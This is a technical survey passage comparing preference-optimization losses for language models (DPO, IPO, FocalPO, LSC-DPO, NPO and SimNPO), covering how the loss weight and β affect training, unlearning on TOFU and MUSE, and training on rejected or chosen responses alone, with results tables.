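Tang and colleagues explain part of this difference with a second-order approximation around a margin of zero. In this approximation, the pull towards the reference model at a given β depends on how fast the weight falls relative to its starting value, or |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This ratio is 1 for the squared loss and 1/2 for the logistic, so near the start DPO needs about twice the β to get the same pull. The approximation fails for the hinge loss, whose weight doesn't change near zero. It also can't explain why the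 exponential loss worked best with a larger β than the squared loss, although both have a ratio of 1, so that difference must come from their behaviour at larger margins.

In a second experiment, they trained on the original human labels and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge 2,000 summaries. All the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were similar. The losses also performed about equally in direct comparisons at β = 0.1.

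The experiments could have missed moderate differences. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 points with 256 prompts and about 1 point with 2,000. The models were also small, even for 2024. Still, the Savage and exponential losses peaked at about the same level, although the Savage loss gives badly misordered pairs little weight and the exponential loss gives them very large weight. Either the treatment of misordered pairs mattered little, or few pairs had margins negative enough for the two losses to differ much.

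### Later results for DPO and IPO

IPO often scores well below DPO in recent benchmarks. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 19.2% for DPO, 8.6% for IPO and 10.1% for SLiC-HF after training Llama3-8B on UltraFeedback. On Qwen3-8B the figures were 17.2%, 14.9% and 12.5%. In *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), IPO trails DPO by 4 to 11 points on three of the four combinations of model and dataset, and leads by 2 points on the fourth.

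These tables give one score per method and don't show how IPO's score changes with β. Qu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 cut DPO's score on Llama3-8B from 19.2% to 10.4%. A poor choice of β could therefore account for a gap as large as the one between DPO and IPO.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, found almost no difference between IPO and DPO. They trained three models to describe limb movements in videos and scored the captions from −100 to 100, with deductions for false claims. Averaged over three random seeds, the models scored 12.6, 20.0 and 22.7 with IPO and 12.0, 19.7 and 22.7 with DPO. Every method in this comparison also had an extra loss that raised the probability of the chosen caption. That loss may have hidden differences by limiting how badly either method could go wrong.

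The same study suggests that a weight can help more when it contains information that the margin lacks. Wang and colleagues knew how serious the error in each rejected caption was. They multiplied the loss by a factor that grew with severity and raised the margin the pair had to reach. Together, these changes improved the DPO scores by 2.0, 3.4 and 2.7 points, far more than replacing the logistic loss with the squared one. Using only the factor or only the raised margin gave a smaller gain on every model.

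The most obvious oddity of the squared loss is that its weight turns negative past the target. Fan and colleagues tested this in ξ-DPO, a related method with no reference model. It takes the average log-probability per token of each response, divides their difference by the absolute value of their sum, and applies a squared loss to the distance from a target, ξ. The standard version shrinks the weight almost to zero past the target, and it scored 57.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with a Llama 3 model. A version with a weight of exactly zero there scored 57.2%, but the ordinary squared loss scored only 21.7%, below the 24.0% of the model before training.

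This is a large effect, yet Tang and colleagues found that the squared and truncated squared losses peaked at similar levels. One likely reason is that with a reference model, every margin starts at zero, so no pair begins past its target. In ξ-DPO, the target was the 95th percentile of the initial gaps, so training with the ordinary squared loss immediately began to undo the model's clearest correct preferences. Fan and colleagues also don't report choosing a new target for the version that did badly.

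### Should misordered pairs get the most weight?

DPO gives its largest weights to the pairs it currently misorders. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is wasteful. It cites *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Angelica Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that DPO rarely corrects pairs the model ranked wrongly before training. But all margins start at zero, so DPO gives those pairs no extra weight at first.

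FocalPO multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ, where p = σ(m) is the probability that the model assigns to the label and γ controls the strength of the change. Differentiating gives the weight

σ(−m) · p^γ · (1 + γ log p).

The two extra factors are close to 1 for well-ordered pairs and smaller for misordered ones. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.05 throughout. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, which a reward model had scored.

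| Training | Llama 3: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3: Arena-Hard | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2 | 33.1 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 33.8 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| FocalPO | 54.7 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, and FocalPO leads in every column. But its weight is much closer to DPO's than the description suggests. The weight is 0.71, 0.47, 0.12 and 0.007 at margins of −2, 0, 2 and 5. Misordered pairs still get the most weight, and the peak is at a margin of about −2.25, although Liu and colleagues place it near zero. They trained Mistral with β = 0.01, where a margin of −2.25 requires a gap of 225 nats in the wrong direction. Between margins of −0.5 and 0.5, the relative weights of pairs differ from DPO's by only about 5%.

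A 6.5-point gain on Llama 3 is surprising for such a small change, and the DPO baseline may explain part of it. Fan and colleagues list DPO at 51.9% for the same starting model and dataset, which would reduce the gain to 2.8 points. They also list an ordinary win rate of 50.8% for DPO, which is higher than FocalPO's 49.8%.

Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite emphasis by multiplying the loss by 1 − p. This version did worse than DPO, and they conclude that training should favour pairs the model already orders correctly. But the opposite version changes DPO's weighting much more than FocalPO does. DPO gives a pair at a margin of −2 about 7.4 times the weight of a pair at +2. FocalPO lowers this ratio to 6.0, while the opposite version raises it to 36. The opposite version also cuts the weight at a margin of 2 from 0.12 to 0.03, so well-ordered pairs stop contributing much sooner. The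 test shows that a strong emphasis on misordered pairs can hurt, but not that DPO's own emphasis is too strong.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They computed the margin of every pair with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, and used DPO to train a different model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, on that subset. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

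| Dataset | Smallest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth on all four datasets, by about 1 point on average. That is roughly the standard error that Qu and colleagues report for single AlpacaEval scores, so the consistency is more convincing than any one difference. The random tenth, which serves as the control, came within about 0.2 points of the full dataset on average, so most of the method's apparent efficiency comes from these datasets containing more pairs than DPO needs.

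Qi and colleagues describe the selected pairs as borderline cases and justify the method by saying that DPO's weight is largest at a margin of zero. That is true only if negative margins are excluded, but they included them and ranked pairs by signed margin, which puts the most badly misordered pairs first. If the scoring model disagreed with at least a tenth of the labels, every pair in the subset was misordered.

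The two studies don't really contradict each other, because they use different margins. FocalPO's weight depends on the current margin of the model being trained, so it changes at every step. Qi and colleagues selected their pairs before training, using another model's margins. They then trained with DPO's usual weight, starting from a margin of zero on every pair. A pair that one model misorders may be easy for another to learn. Their result is therefore evidence about which data to buy or keep, but offers little evidence about which function of the margin to use during training.

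### Why changing β is not a clean ablation

Changing β affects more than the weight. A small β keeps the weights near one half and a large β makes them fade quickly, but β also multiplies the whole update and determines how far the trained model can move from the reference model. For a pair with a gap of g nats between its log-ratios, the coefficient on both terms is β · σ(−βg). The table gives this coefficient for a pair misordered by 20 nats and a pair ordered correctly by 20 nats.

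| β | Coefficient at −20 nats | Coefficient at +20 nats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0055 | 0.0045 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.012 | 7.4 |

Doubling β from 0.05 to 0.1 more than doubles the coefficient on the misordered pair and slightly lowers the one on the well-ordered pair. In general, a small increase in β raises the coefficient when the margin is below about 1.28 and lowers it above that. Fan and colleagues make the same point about SimPO, where a larger β strengthens updates on misordered pairs and filters out pairs the model already separates well. The optimizer cancels much of the change in overall scale, but not the change in the ratio between pairs.

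Third, β changes the solution itself. When labels conflict three to one, DPO's margin settles at 1.1 whatever β is, so the gap is 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01. IPO's target gap also grows as β falls. A smaller β therefore makes the weights more even and also lets the policy move further from the reference model, and a run's final score isn't enough to separate the two effects.

The best β also varies with the data. Fan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier method, β-DPO, on pairs of responses that were close in quality and pairs that were far apart. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 37% and 33% on the close pairs, but rose from 7% to 28% and 31% on the distant ones. They attribute this to the way β redistributes weight between pairs, which is plausible, but β also changes how far the model can drift from the reference model, and that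 could produce the same pattern.

SimPO has another setting, a target margin γ (unrelated to FocalPO's γ), that isolates the weight somewhat better. It changes the weight from σ(−m) to σ(γ − m), so a larger γ delays the fading without rescaling the update. Fan and colleagues varied γ on Pythia 2.8B while holding β fixed. On close pairs, with β = 2, the win rate was 49.5% at γ = 1 and 3.2% at γ = 6. With γ = 6, the weight stays above 0.95 until the margin passes 3, which at β = 2 requires a difference of 1.5 nats per token between the responses. The weight was therefore probably almost constant for most of that run. On distant pairs, with β = 10, γ hardly affected the win rate, which was 30.2% at γ = 1 and 31.5% at γ = 6.

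### Holding the average weight steady

Qu and colleagues designed LSC-DPO (learning-signal-controlled DPO) to stop the weight from falling too far. At each step, the method computes the average margin of the batch and compares it with a target margin. If the average is too high, it lowers β, and if the average is too low, it raises β:

new β = β · exp(−η · (average margin − target margin)),

where η sets the speed of the correction. A target margin of 0.4 corresponds to a weight of 0.401. This is the weight at the average margin, which is close to the average weight when margins don't vary much. The control begins only after the weight has dropped to a chosen threshold, which happened at step 84 in the run they analyse most closely.

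With its best targets, LSC-DPO reached length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 22.7% with Llama3-8B and 22.1% with Qwen3-8B, 3.5 and 4.9 points above DPO. Linear, exponential and cosine schedules that moved β between the same start and end values scored 19.1% to 20.3% on Llama3-8B, so lowering β over time was not enough by itself to match LSC-DPO.

| Target weight | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
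| 0.450 | 4.3 | 18.6 |
| 0.426 | 14.7 | 21.1 |
| 0.413 | 20.9 | 22.1 |
| 0.401 | 22.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.378 | 20.7 | 17.8 |
| 0.332 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 19.2 | 17.2 |

In the ordinary DPO runs, the weight settled at 0.343 on Llama3-8B and 0.379 on Qwen3-8B. Keeping it moderately higher helped, but with a target of 0.45, Llama3-8B scored below the 6.8% it had before DPO, probably because such a high target makes training resemble the flat-weight method. The controller lowers β whenever the gaps grow, so the weights stay close to one half and nothing slows the growth. Qwen3-8B didn't collapse at the same target, so the limit depends on the model.

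LSC-DPO adjusts β, which affects the average weight, the relative weights of pairs, and the size of the factor in front of the update. Take two pairs with gaps of 20 and 60 nats at β = 0.01. Their weights are 0.450 and 0.354, a ratio of 1.27. If both gaps double, DPO's weights become 0.401 and 0.231, a ratio of 1.73. LSC-DPO with a target margin of 0.4 would halve β, which restores the original weights and their ratio but also halves the factor in front of the update. In the LSC-DPO experiments, the average gradient before clipping was about 19% smaller than in DPO after control of β began, although the average weight was higher.

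The gains also depend on tuning. Qu and colleagues used a preliminary study on other data to narrow the range of targets, but the best target within that range differed between the two models. With the target that was best for Llama, Qwen3-8B would have gained only 1.7 points over DPO. DPO did best with the smallest fixed β they tried, 0.01, so an even smaller value might have closed part of the gap.

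LSC-DPO was less sensitive to the initial β than DPO. When Qu and colleagues raised the initial β from 0.01 to 0.8, DPO's score fell from 19.2% to 6.6% and LSC-DPO's from 22.7% to 15.2%. They suspected that LSC-DPO runs with a large initial β scored lower because their weights fell too quickly before the control took effect. They raised the later target enough to make up the missing total weight, and the score of the run that started at 0.8 rose to 19.7%. This is decent evidence that the total weight over a run matters, though the correction again works by lowering β.

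A change to the weight that improves AlpacaEval scores by a few points may not make a model better in general. Qu and colleagues re-evaluated publicly released Llama3-8B models on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4.1 as the judge because the original judge was no longer available. The model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 26.4%, ahead of SimPO at 20.1%, DPO at 16.3%, IPO at 13.4% and SLiC-HF at 7.7%.

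### The logistic weight or any shrinking weight?

The evidence supports a weight that shrinks as the margin grows, but it doesn't favor DPO's logistic function. In the only broad comparison that tuned β for each loss, functions with very different shapes reached about the same peak performance. The weight can fade gradually or reach zero at a target margin, and its exact form seems to matter less than whether it falls soon enough to limit drift. The bad results with SimPO's large γ and LSC-DPO's high target are consistent with this, although both methods also changed other things.

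The case for shrinking the weight is strongest for well-ordered pairs. For misordered pairs, nobody has shown that the weight needs to keep rising as the margin becomes more negative, and the Savage loss did well with a weight that doesn't. A decisive test would train a current model with several of these losses, tune β for each, and compare checkpoints at the same KL divergence from the reference model. It would also need to report how many pairs reach strongly negative margins, since the weight there can't matter if hardly any do.

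## Removing the chosen term: training on rejected responses alone

Without the chosen term, DPO only lowers the probability of rejected responses, and only the weight slows the decrease. Some developers want this for unlearning, where they usually have examples of the text a model should forget but no better answer to replace it with. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) adapted DPO to this problem in *Negative Preference Optimization*, and their method (NPO) is the best-studied version of DPO without the chosen term.

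### NPO and its weight

Write r for the probability of the unwanted response under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, so that log r is the log-ratio. NPO deletes the chosen log-ratio from the DPO loss and multiplies the result by 2/β:

loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log r) = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β).

The derivative of log(1 + r^β) with respect to log r is β · r^β / (r^β + 1). The factor 2/β cancels the β, so the update is −∇ log π(rejected) multiplied by

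weight = 2r^β / (r^β + 1).

Training starts at r = 1, where the weight is 1. At β = 0.1, the weight is about 0.54 when the response's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats, 0.24 at 20 nats and 0.013 at 50 nats.

The older approach to unlearning is gradient ascent, which raises the ordinary prediction loss on the unwanted text. Its update is −∇ log π(rejected) with a constant weight of 1. For a single response, NPO's update has the same direction and the same initial strength, and the only difference is that NPO's weight then falls.

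Training on rejected responses alone tests the effect of a shrinking weight more cleanly than DPO and the unlikelihood baseline, which include a chosen term that can hide or cause damage. In DPO, β multiplies the whole update, but the factor 2/β in NPO cancels that effect, so β only sets how quickly the weight shrinks. For a response whose log-probability has fallen by 20 nats, the weight is 0.90 at β = 0.01 and 0.24 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

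However, this comparison doesn't show what the weight does for preference pairs. NPO's weight depends on how far the rejected response's log-probability has fallen, while DPO's depends on the gap between two responses. If both responses in a pair fall by 50 nats, DPO's margin is still zero and its weight is still 0.5, so the weight does nothing to slow a fall that both responses share. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, also caution against applying results from rejected-only training to DPO. Gradient ascent lacks a reference model too, so comparing it with NPO has the same confound as the unlikelihood baseline.

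### How fast the two methods diverge

NPO's loss can't go below zero, but it keeps falling as r approaches zero, so NPO, like gradient ascent, never stops lowering the response's log-probability. The two differ in speed, much as DPO and flat-weight training do. If the length of the gradient stays constant, NPO at β = 0.1 has lowered the log-probability by about 22 nats when gradient ascent has lowered it by 50, and by about 46 nats when gradient ascent has lowered it by 500.

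Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. They assume that there are no more examples to forget than parameters, and that these examples barely overlap. Under those assumptions, the distance from the starting model, measured on the examples to forget, grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. The theorem doesn't cover language models or training that also includes data to keep.

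A small experiment in the same paper gives some evidence on whether stopping gradient ascent early would work as well as NPO. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier with 128 parameters to forget 200 examples and keep 1,000 others. They chose each method's learning rate separately and plotted the damage on the examples to keep against the progress on the examples to forget. NPO had the better trade-off even without training on the examples to keep, and its curve approached gradient ascent's as β approached zero.

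If NPO had only slowed learning by the same amount on every example, the two paths would have coincided. They didn't, so the weight must have helped partly by treating examples differently. The collapse reported in the DPO paper wasn't enough to establish this. The classifier is tiny, but the experiment used plain gradient descent, so an adaptive optimizer couldn't have affected the result.

### The TOFU comparison

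The TOFU benchmark contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all the pairs, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, using five random seeds. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never been trained on those authors.

TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a model trained only on the remaining authors. The test uses the probabilities the two models give to wrong answers relative to correct ones. A value above 0.05 counts as success. Model utility combines nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general knowledge.

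When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. For 5%, only NPO and its variants achieved a forget quality above 0.05. For 10%, only NPO with a retain loss, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining authors, exceeded 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility. With the retain loss weighted more heavily, NPO also exceeded 0.05 when forgetting 90% of the authors.

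*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind ξ-DPO, gives exact figures for a similar comparison. The last row shows the paper's own method, SimNPO.

| Training | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00 |
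| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

With a retain loss, gradient ascent preserves almost as much utility as NPO, but the two methods differ greatly in forget quality. This TOFU metric measures how closely a model resembles one that never saw the old answers, so it penalises lowering their probability too much as well as too little. TOFU therefore favours a method that slows down when that probability is about right, whereas preference training has no such target.

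Early stopping might also have narrowed the gap. Zhang and colleagues compared each method at its best epoch, which is fairer than comparing final models. But on the larger tasks they checked only once per epoch. When the task is to forget 5% of the authors, an epoch is six or seven updates, so gradient ascent could have peaked between two checks. Fan and colleagues searched over settings for NPO and SimNPO but used the benchmark's standard settings for gradient ascent.

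The retain loss contributes to NPO's results. On the 10% task, raising its coefficient from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, though 5 was too high for forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The retain loss may also make the shrinking weight more effective at slowing training. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, partly undoes that slowing when NPO is used alone, as RMSprop does in DPO, but does so less easily when the retain gradient stays large.

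### Is NPO's weight well chosen?

Fan and colleagues object that NPO measures progress against the wrong standard. Early in training, its weight is close to 1 for every response, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent and the model quickly loses utility. Later, the weight reflects how far a response's probability has fallen rather than how much of the response the model still retains.

To test this, Fan and colleagues trained a model on one half of a forget set but not the other, then tried to make it forget both. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.00 on the memorised half and 0.47 on the other. SimNPO reached 0.70 on both and kept more utility (0.57 against 0.49). A better explanation than the one Fan and colleagues give is that a memorised response's log-probability has further to fall, but NPO's weight fades after the same drop wherever the response starts. They explain that NPO gives memorised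 responses a smaller weight because their reference probability is high, which isn't quite right, because all the weights start at 1 and then depend only on how far the log-probability has fallen.

SimNPO replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token. If a is this average and L is the number of tokens, the weight is

2σ(β · a) / L.

With β = 2.5, which is within the range Fan and colleagues searched, the numerator is 0.87 when the average token has a probability of 0.9 and 0.006 when it has a probability of 0.1. So a response that is already unlikely gets little weight from the first update onward.

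SimNPO's gains over NPO vary by benchmark. On TOFU, the improvement in forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99 means little, because at either value the test can't distinguish the model from the ideal one. The evidence is stronger on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting real text. A model trained with SimNPO to forget the Harry Potter books scored 48.3 on questions about material to keep, compared with 23.7 for NPO and 74.5 for a model that never saw the books. On WMDP, which tests for hazardous biological knowledge, both methods cut accuracy from 65% to 26%. Accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, fell from 59% to 48% with SimNPO and to 44% with NPO.

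SimNPO removes the reference model and divides by length. Fan and colleagues partly separate the effects of these two changes by setting β to zero, which leaves a constant weight divided by length. This version had much better forget quality than ordinary gradient ascent with a retain loss, so some of SimNPO's advantage comes from dividing by length. In a sweep over β, however, forget quality fell towards zero when β was too small, so the fading of the weight still matters.

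Models trained with a fading weight can still produce broken text. When asked about one author's writing style, both the NPO and the SimNPO model repeated the word "running".

### Can rejected-only training improve a model?

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that training on wrong answers alone can make a model better at mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions, and a program checked the final answers. One run lowered the probability of the wrong solutions and ignored the correct ones. Another raised the probability of the correct solutions and ignored the wrong ones. Runs with PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, used both correct and wrong solutions.

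Zhu and colleagues report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows whether the model can find the answer at all. The last row of the table gives results for a mixture that weights correct solutions one-tenth as much as wrong ones.

| Training | MATH: pass@1 | MATH: pass@256 | AIME 2025: pass@1 | AIME 2025: pass@256 | AMC23: pass@1 | AMC23: pass@256 |
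|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Mixture | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on wrong solutions alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as PPO's 13.4. It didn't reduce pass@256 on any test, while training on correct solutions alone cut it by almost 6 points on MATH. The AIME differences at pass@256 are weak evidence because that test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

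Before this training, the model could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, and that figure didn't change. The training seems to have moved probability towards solutions the model could already produce. Results with Qwen3-4B fit this interpretation. Zhu and colleagues trained it with its reasoning mode off, and its pass@1 on MATH reached 94.0%, close to the 94.5% that the same model scores with reasoning on. Training on correct solutions alone didn't improve its score.

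The result doesn't transfer directly to DPO. A program had verified that the solutions were wrong, whereas a rejected response in a preference pair may be good but worse than the chosen one. The solutions also came from the current model, while DPO uses a fixed dataset.

Training on fresh samples has much the same effect as a shrinking weight. Every wrong solution gets the same reward of −1, but training can penalise a solution only when the model writes it. On average, the push against a solution is proportional to its current probability, so it weakens as the solution becomes rare. Gradient ascent on a fixed dataset keeps penalising the same response even after the model has stopped producing it. Zhu and colleagues also used PPO's clipping, which stops the push on a token once it has lost 20% of the probability it had when the model wrote the solution.

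Despite those limits, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong solutions alone, but not with the mixture, so a small positive term appears to stabilise training. The experiments used only Qwen models, which start out strong in mathematics.

The case for dropping the chosen term is weaker for preference data. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, wanted to train only on human-labeled harmful responses, because many chosen responses in safety datasets are also toxic. They point out that deleting the chosen response from DPO leaves log(1 + r^β), which is NPO's loss up to a constant factor, and argue that minimising it would make the model forget too much. This doesn't necessarily conflict with NPO's success on TOFU, because the forget sets in TOFU's main tests have at most a few hundred questions, while Duan and colleagues had about 14,000 prompts.

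Distributional dispreference optimization samples several responses from the model itself and uses their average log-ratio in place of the chosen response's log-ratio in DPO. In the reported experiments, it produced less harmful responses than DPO and other baselines, at comparable quality. But the update still has a chosen term, which raises the probability of the model's own responses instead of human-chosen ones, so the method's success isn't evidence for training on rejected responses alone.

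### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so when one response loses probability, others must gain. Which ones gain depends on how likely the penalised response was. Take a single next token with probability p. A gradient-ascent step of size η lowers its logit by η · (1 − p) and raises the logit of every other token k by η · p_k, where p_k is that token's probability. To a first approximation, the log-probability of token k changes by

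η · (p_k + p − S),

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. When the penalised token is likely, p can exceed S, and every alternative gains. When it is very unlikely, only tokens with a probability above roughly S gain, and the others lose probability along with the penalised one.

The table shows one step with η = 1 for a model that chooses between four tokens.

| Token | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
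|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Penalising D lowers it by only 0.8 points, yet A gains 8.3 points, nearly all from B and C. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland analysed this in 2025 and named it the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces their demonstration with multiclass logistic regression, which shows that the effect isn't specific to language models. *SPS* (2026) offers a shorter derivation that changes only the penalised token's logit. The squeezing happens because a real gradient step raises the logits of likely tokens most, but the derivation leaves this out, so all the other tokens would gain by the same percentage.

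*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that negative feedback collapses a model onto a few dominant answers. But Zhu and colleagues found that their model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, stayed near its starting level when trained on wrong solutions alone and fell quickly when trained on correct solutions alone.

The probability of the penalised tokens helps reconcile the two positions. A model's own mistakes consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, so penalising them resembles the last column of the table. A fixed rejected response from another model can contain many unlikely tokens like D. A model still occasionally samples an unlikely token itself, and the squeezing from penalising it might contribute to the decline in Zhu and colleagues' longer runs, though they didn't test this.

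The weights in NPO and DPO do not protect against squeezing at the start of training. They depend on how far a response's probability has moved from its value under the reference model, so a response that was already very unlikely still gets the full starting weight. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, similarly finds that DPO's weight often fails to suppress the rejected gradient for "easy negatives", which the model has already learned to avoid.

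A weight based on current probability avoids this problem. SimNPO uses one, as does *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to reason by steering them away from flawed solutions. In Negative Self-Distillation, the push on a token's logit is proportional to p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², where p is the token's probability. This expression peaks at 0.125 when p is two thirds and falls to 0.0025 when p is 0.01. With gradient ascent, the push at those probabilities is 0.33 and 0.99.

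## Removing the rejected term, or changing the rejected response

Without its rejected term, DPO only raises the probability of chosen responses and comes close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If that is enough, developers could use supervised fine-tuning instead, which needs no rejected responses and no second model in memory.

Researchers can test whether the rejected term matters by dropping the rejected response from training and comparing the result with DPO. They can also keep DPO as it is and swap in better or worse rejected responses, which tests the effect of the data. Even if DPO works equally well with two sets of rejected responses, the term may be helping with both, so the second test can't show that the term is unnecessary.

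### Supervised training on the chosen responses

The DPO paper includes a baseline called Preferred-FT, which is supervised training on only the chosen responses, with a constant weight. For TL;DR summarization, Rafailov and colleagues started Preferred-FT, DPO and PPO from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model and used GPT-4 to compare their summaries with reference summaries. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%. Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the starting model.

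This may be largely because a similar model had written the TL;DR pairs, so imitating the chosen summaries probably couldn't teach the starting model much.

In the dialogue task, no fine-tuned model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues trained one with Preferred-FT and then applied DPO to it. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 preferred to the chosen replies in the test set. This shows that DPO can improve a model already trained on the chosen responses, but the experiment doesn't compare DPO with and without the rejected term from the same starting model.

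Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, made the comparison more systematically. Their cleanest test is a toy problem in which a response is 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and one of two known formulas gives the reward. They started with a method that imitates only the highest-reward response out of several, then added a term that lowers the probability of the worse responses, much like the unlikelihood baseline. The added term substantially improved the result under both formulas and closed the gap to IPO. It also moved the model further from its starting point.

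The language-model experiments compared DPO with Preferred-FT on three artificial tasks about length. DPO did clearly better when shorter responses were always better. It also did better when 95% of the responses in the data had been cut to random, mostly short lengths. The two methods performed about the same when the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the model already tended to produce. On two ordinary preference datasets, DPO improved much more than Preferred-FT, as scored by a separate reward model. These tests used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. These models are small and old, but it is plausible that the rejected term matters most when the model has to move far from what it already does.

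Tajwar and colleagues' theorem also shows only that some dataset exists on which the rejected term widens the gap between the two responses at least as fast as training on the chosen responses alone. Whether it does so on real data has to be tested experimentally.

Preferred-FT removes DPO's weight and reference model along with the rejected term. There seems to be no published chosen-only run that keeps the weight, but the Preferred-FT results give some idea of what one would do. Tajwar and colleagues found that Preferred-FT raised the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs, so the gap between them grew much less than under DPO. If the margin m stays near zero, the weight σ(−m) stays near one half, and keeping it would make little difference.

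Deleting the rejected log-ratio from the loss would make more difference, because training would then slow down on chosen responses the model has already learned, which might limit overfitting.

### Learning from responses worse than the model's own

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that DPO can succeed even when the chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes, though it should fail in that case if it worked mainly by imitating them. They removed from UltraFeedback every response written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained two Llama models on the rest. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses itself and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, including knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

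| Model trained | Chosen responses | Before | Chosen-only | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | From weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | From weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

With the same prompts and chosen responses, training on only the chosen responses lowered scores in every case, while DPO raised them in every case. The DPO gains were small (0.4 to 1.2 points), and the losses from chosen-only training were mostly larger. When Geng and colleagues swapped the labels in the last experiment, so that the weaker model's responses became the chosen ones, the average fell to 63.2. The improvement therefore depended on which response DPO made more likely and which it made less likely, and was not a general effect of more training.

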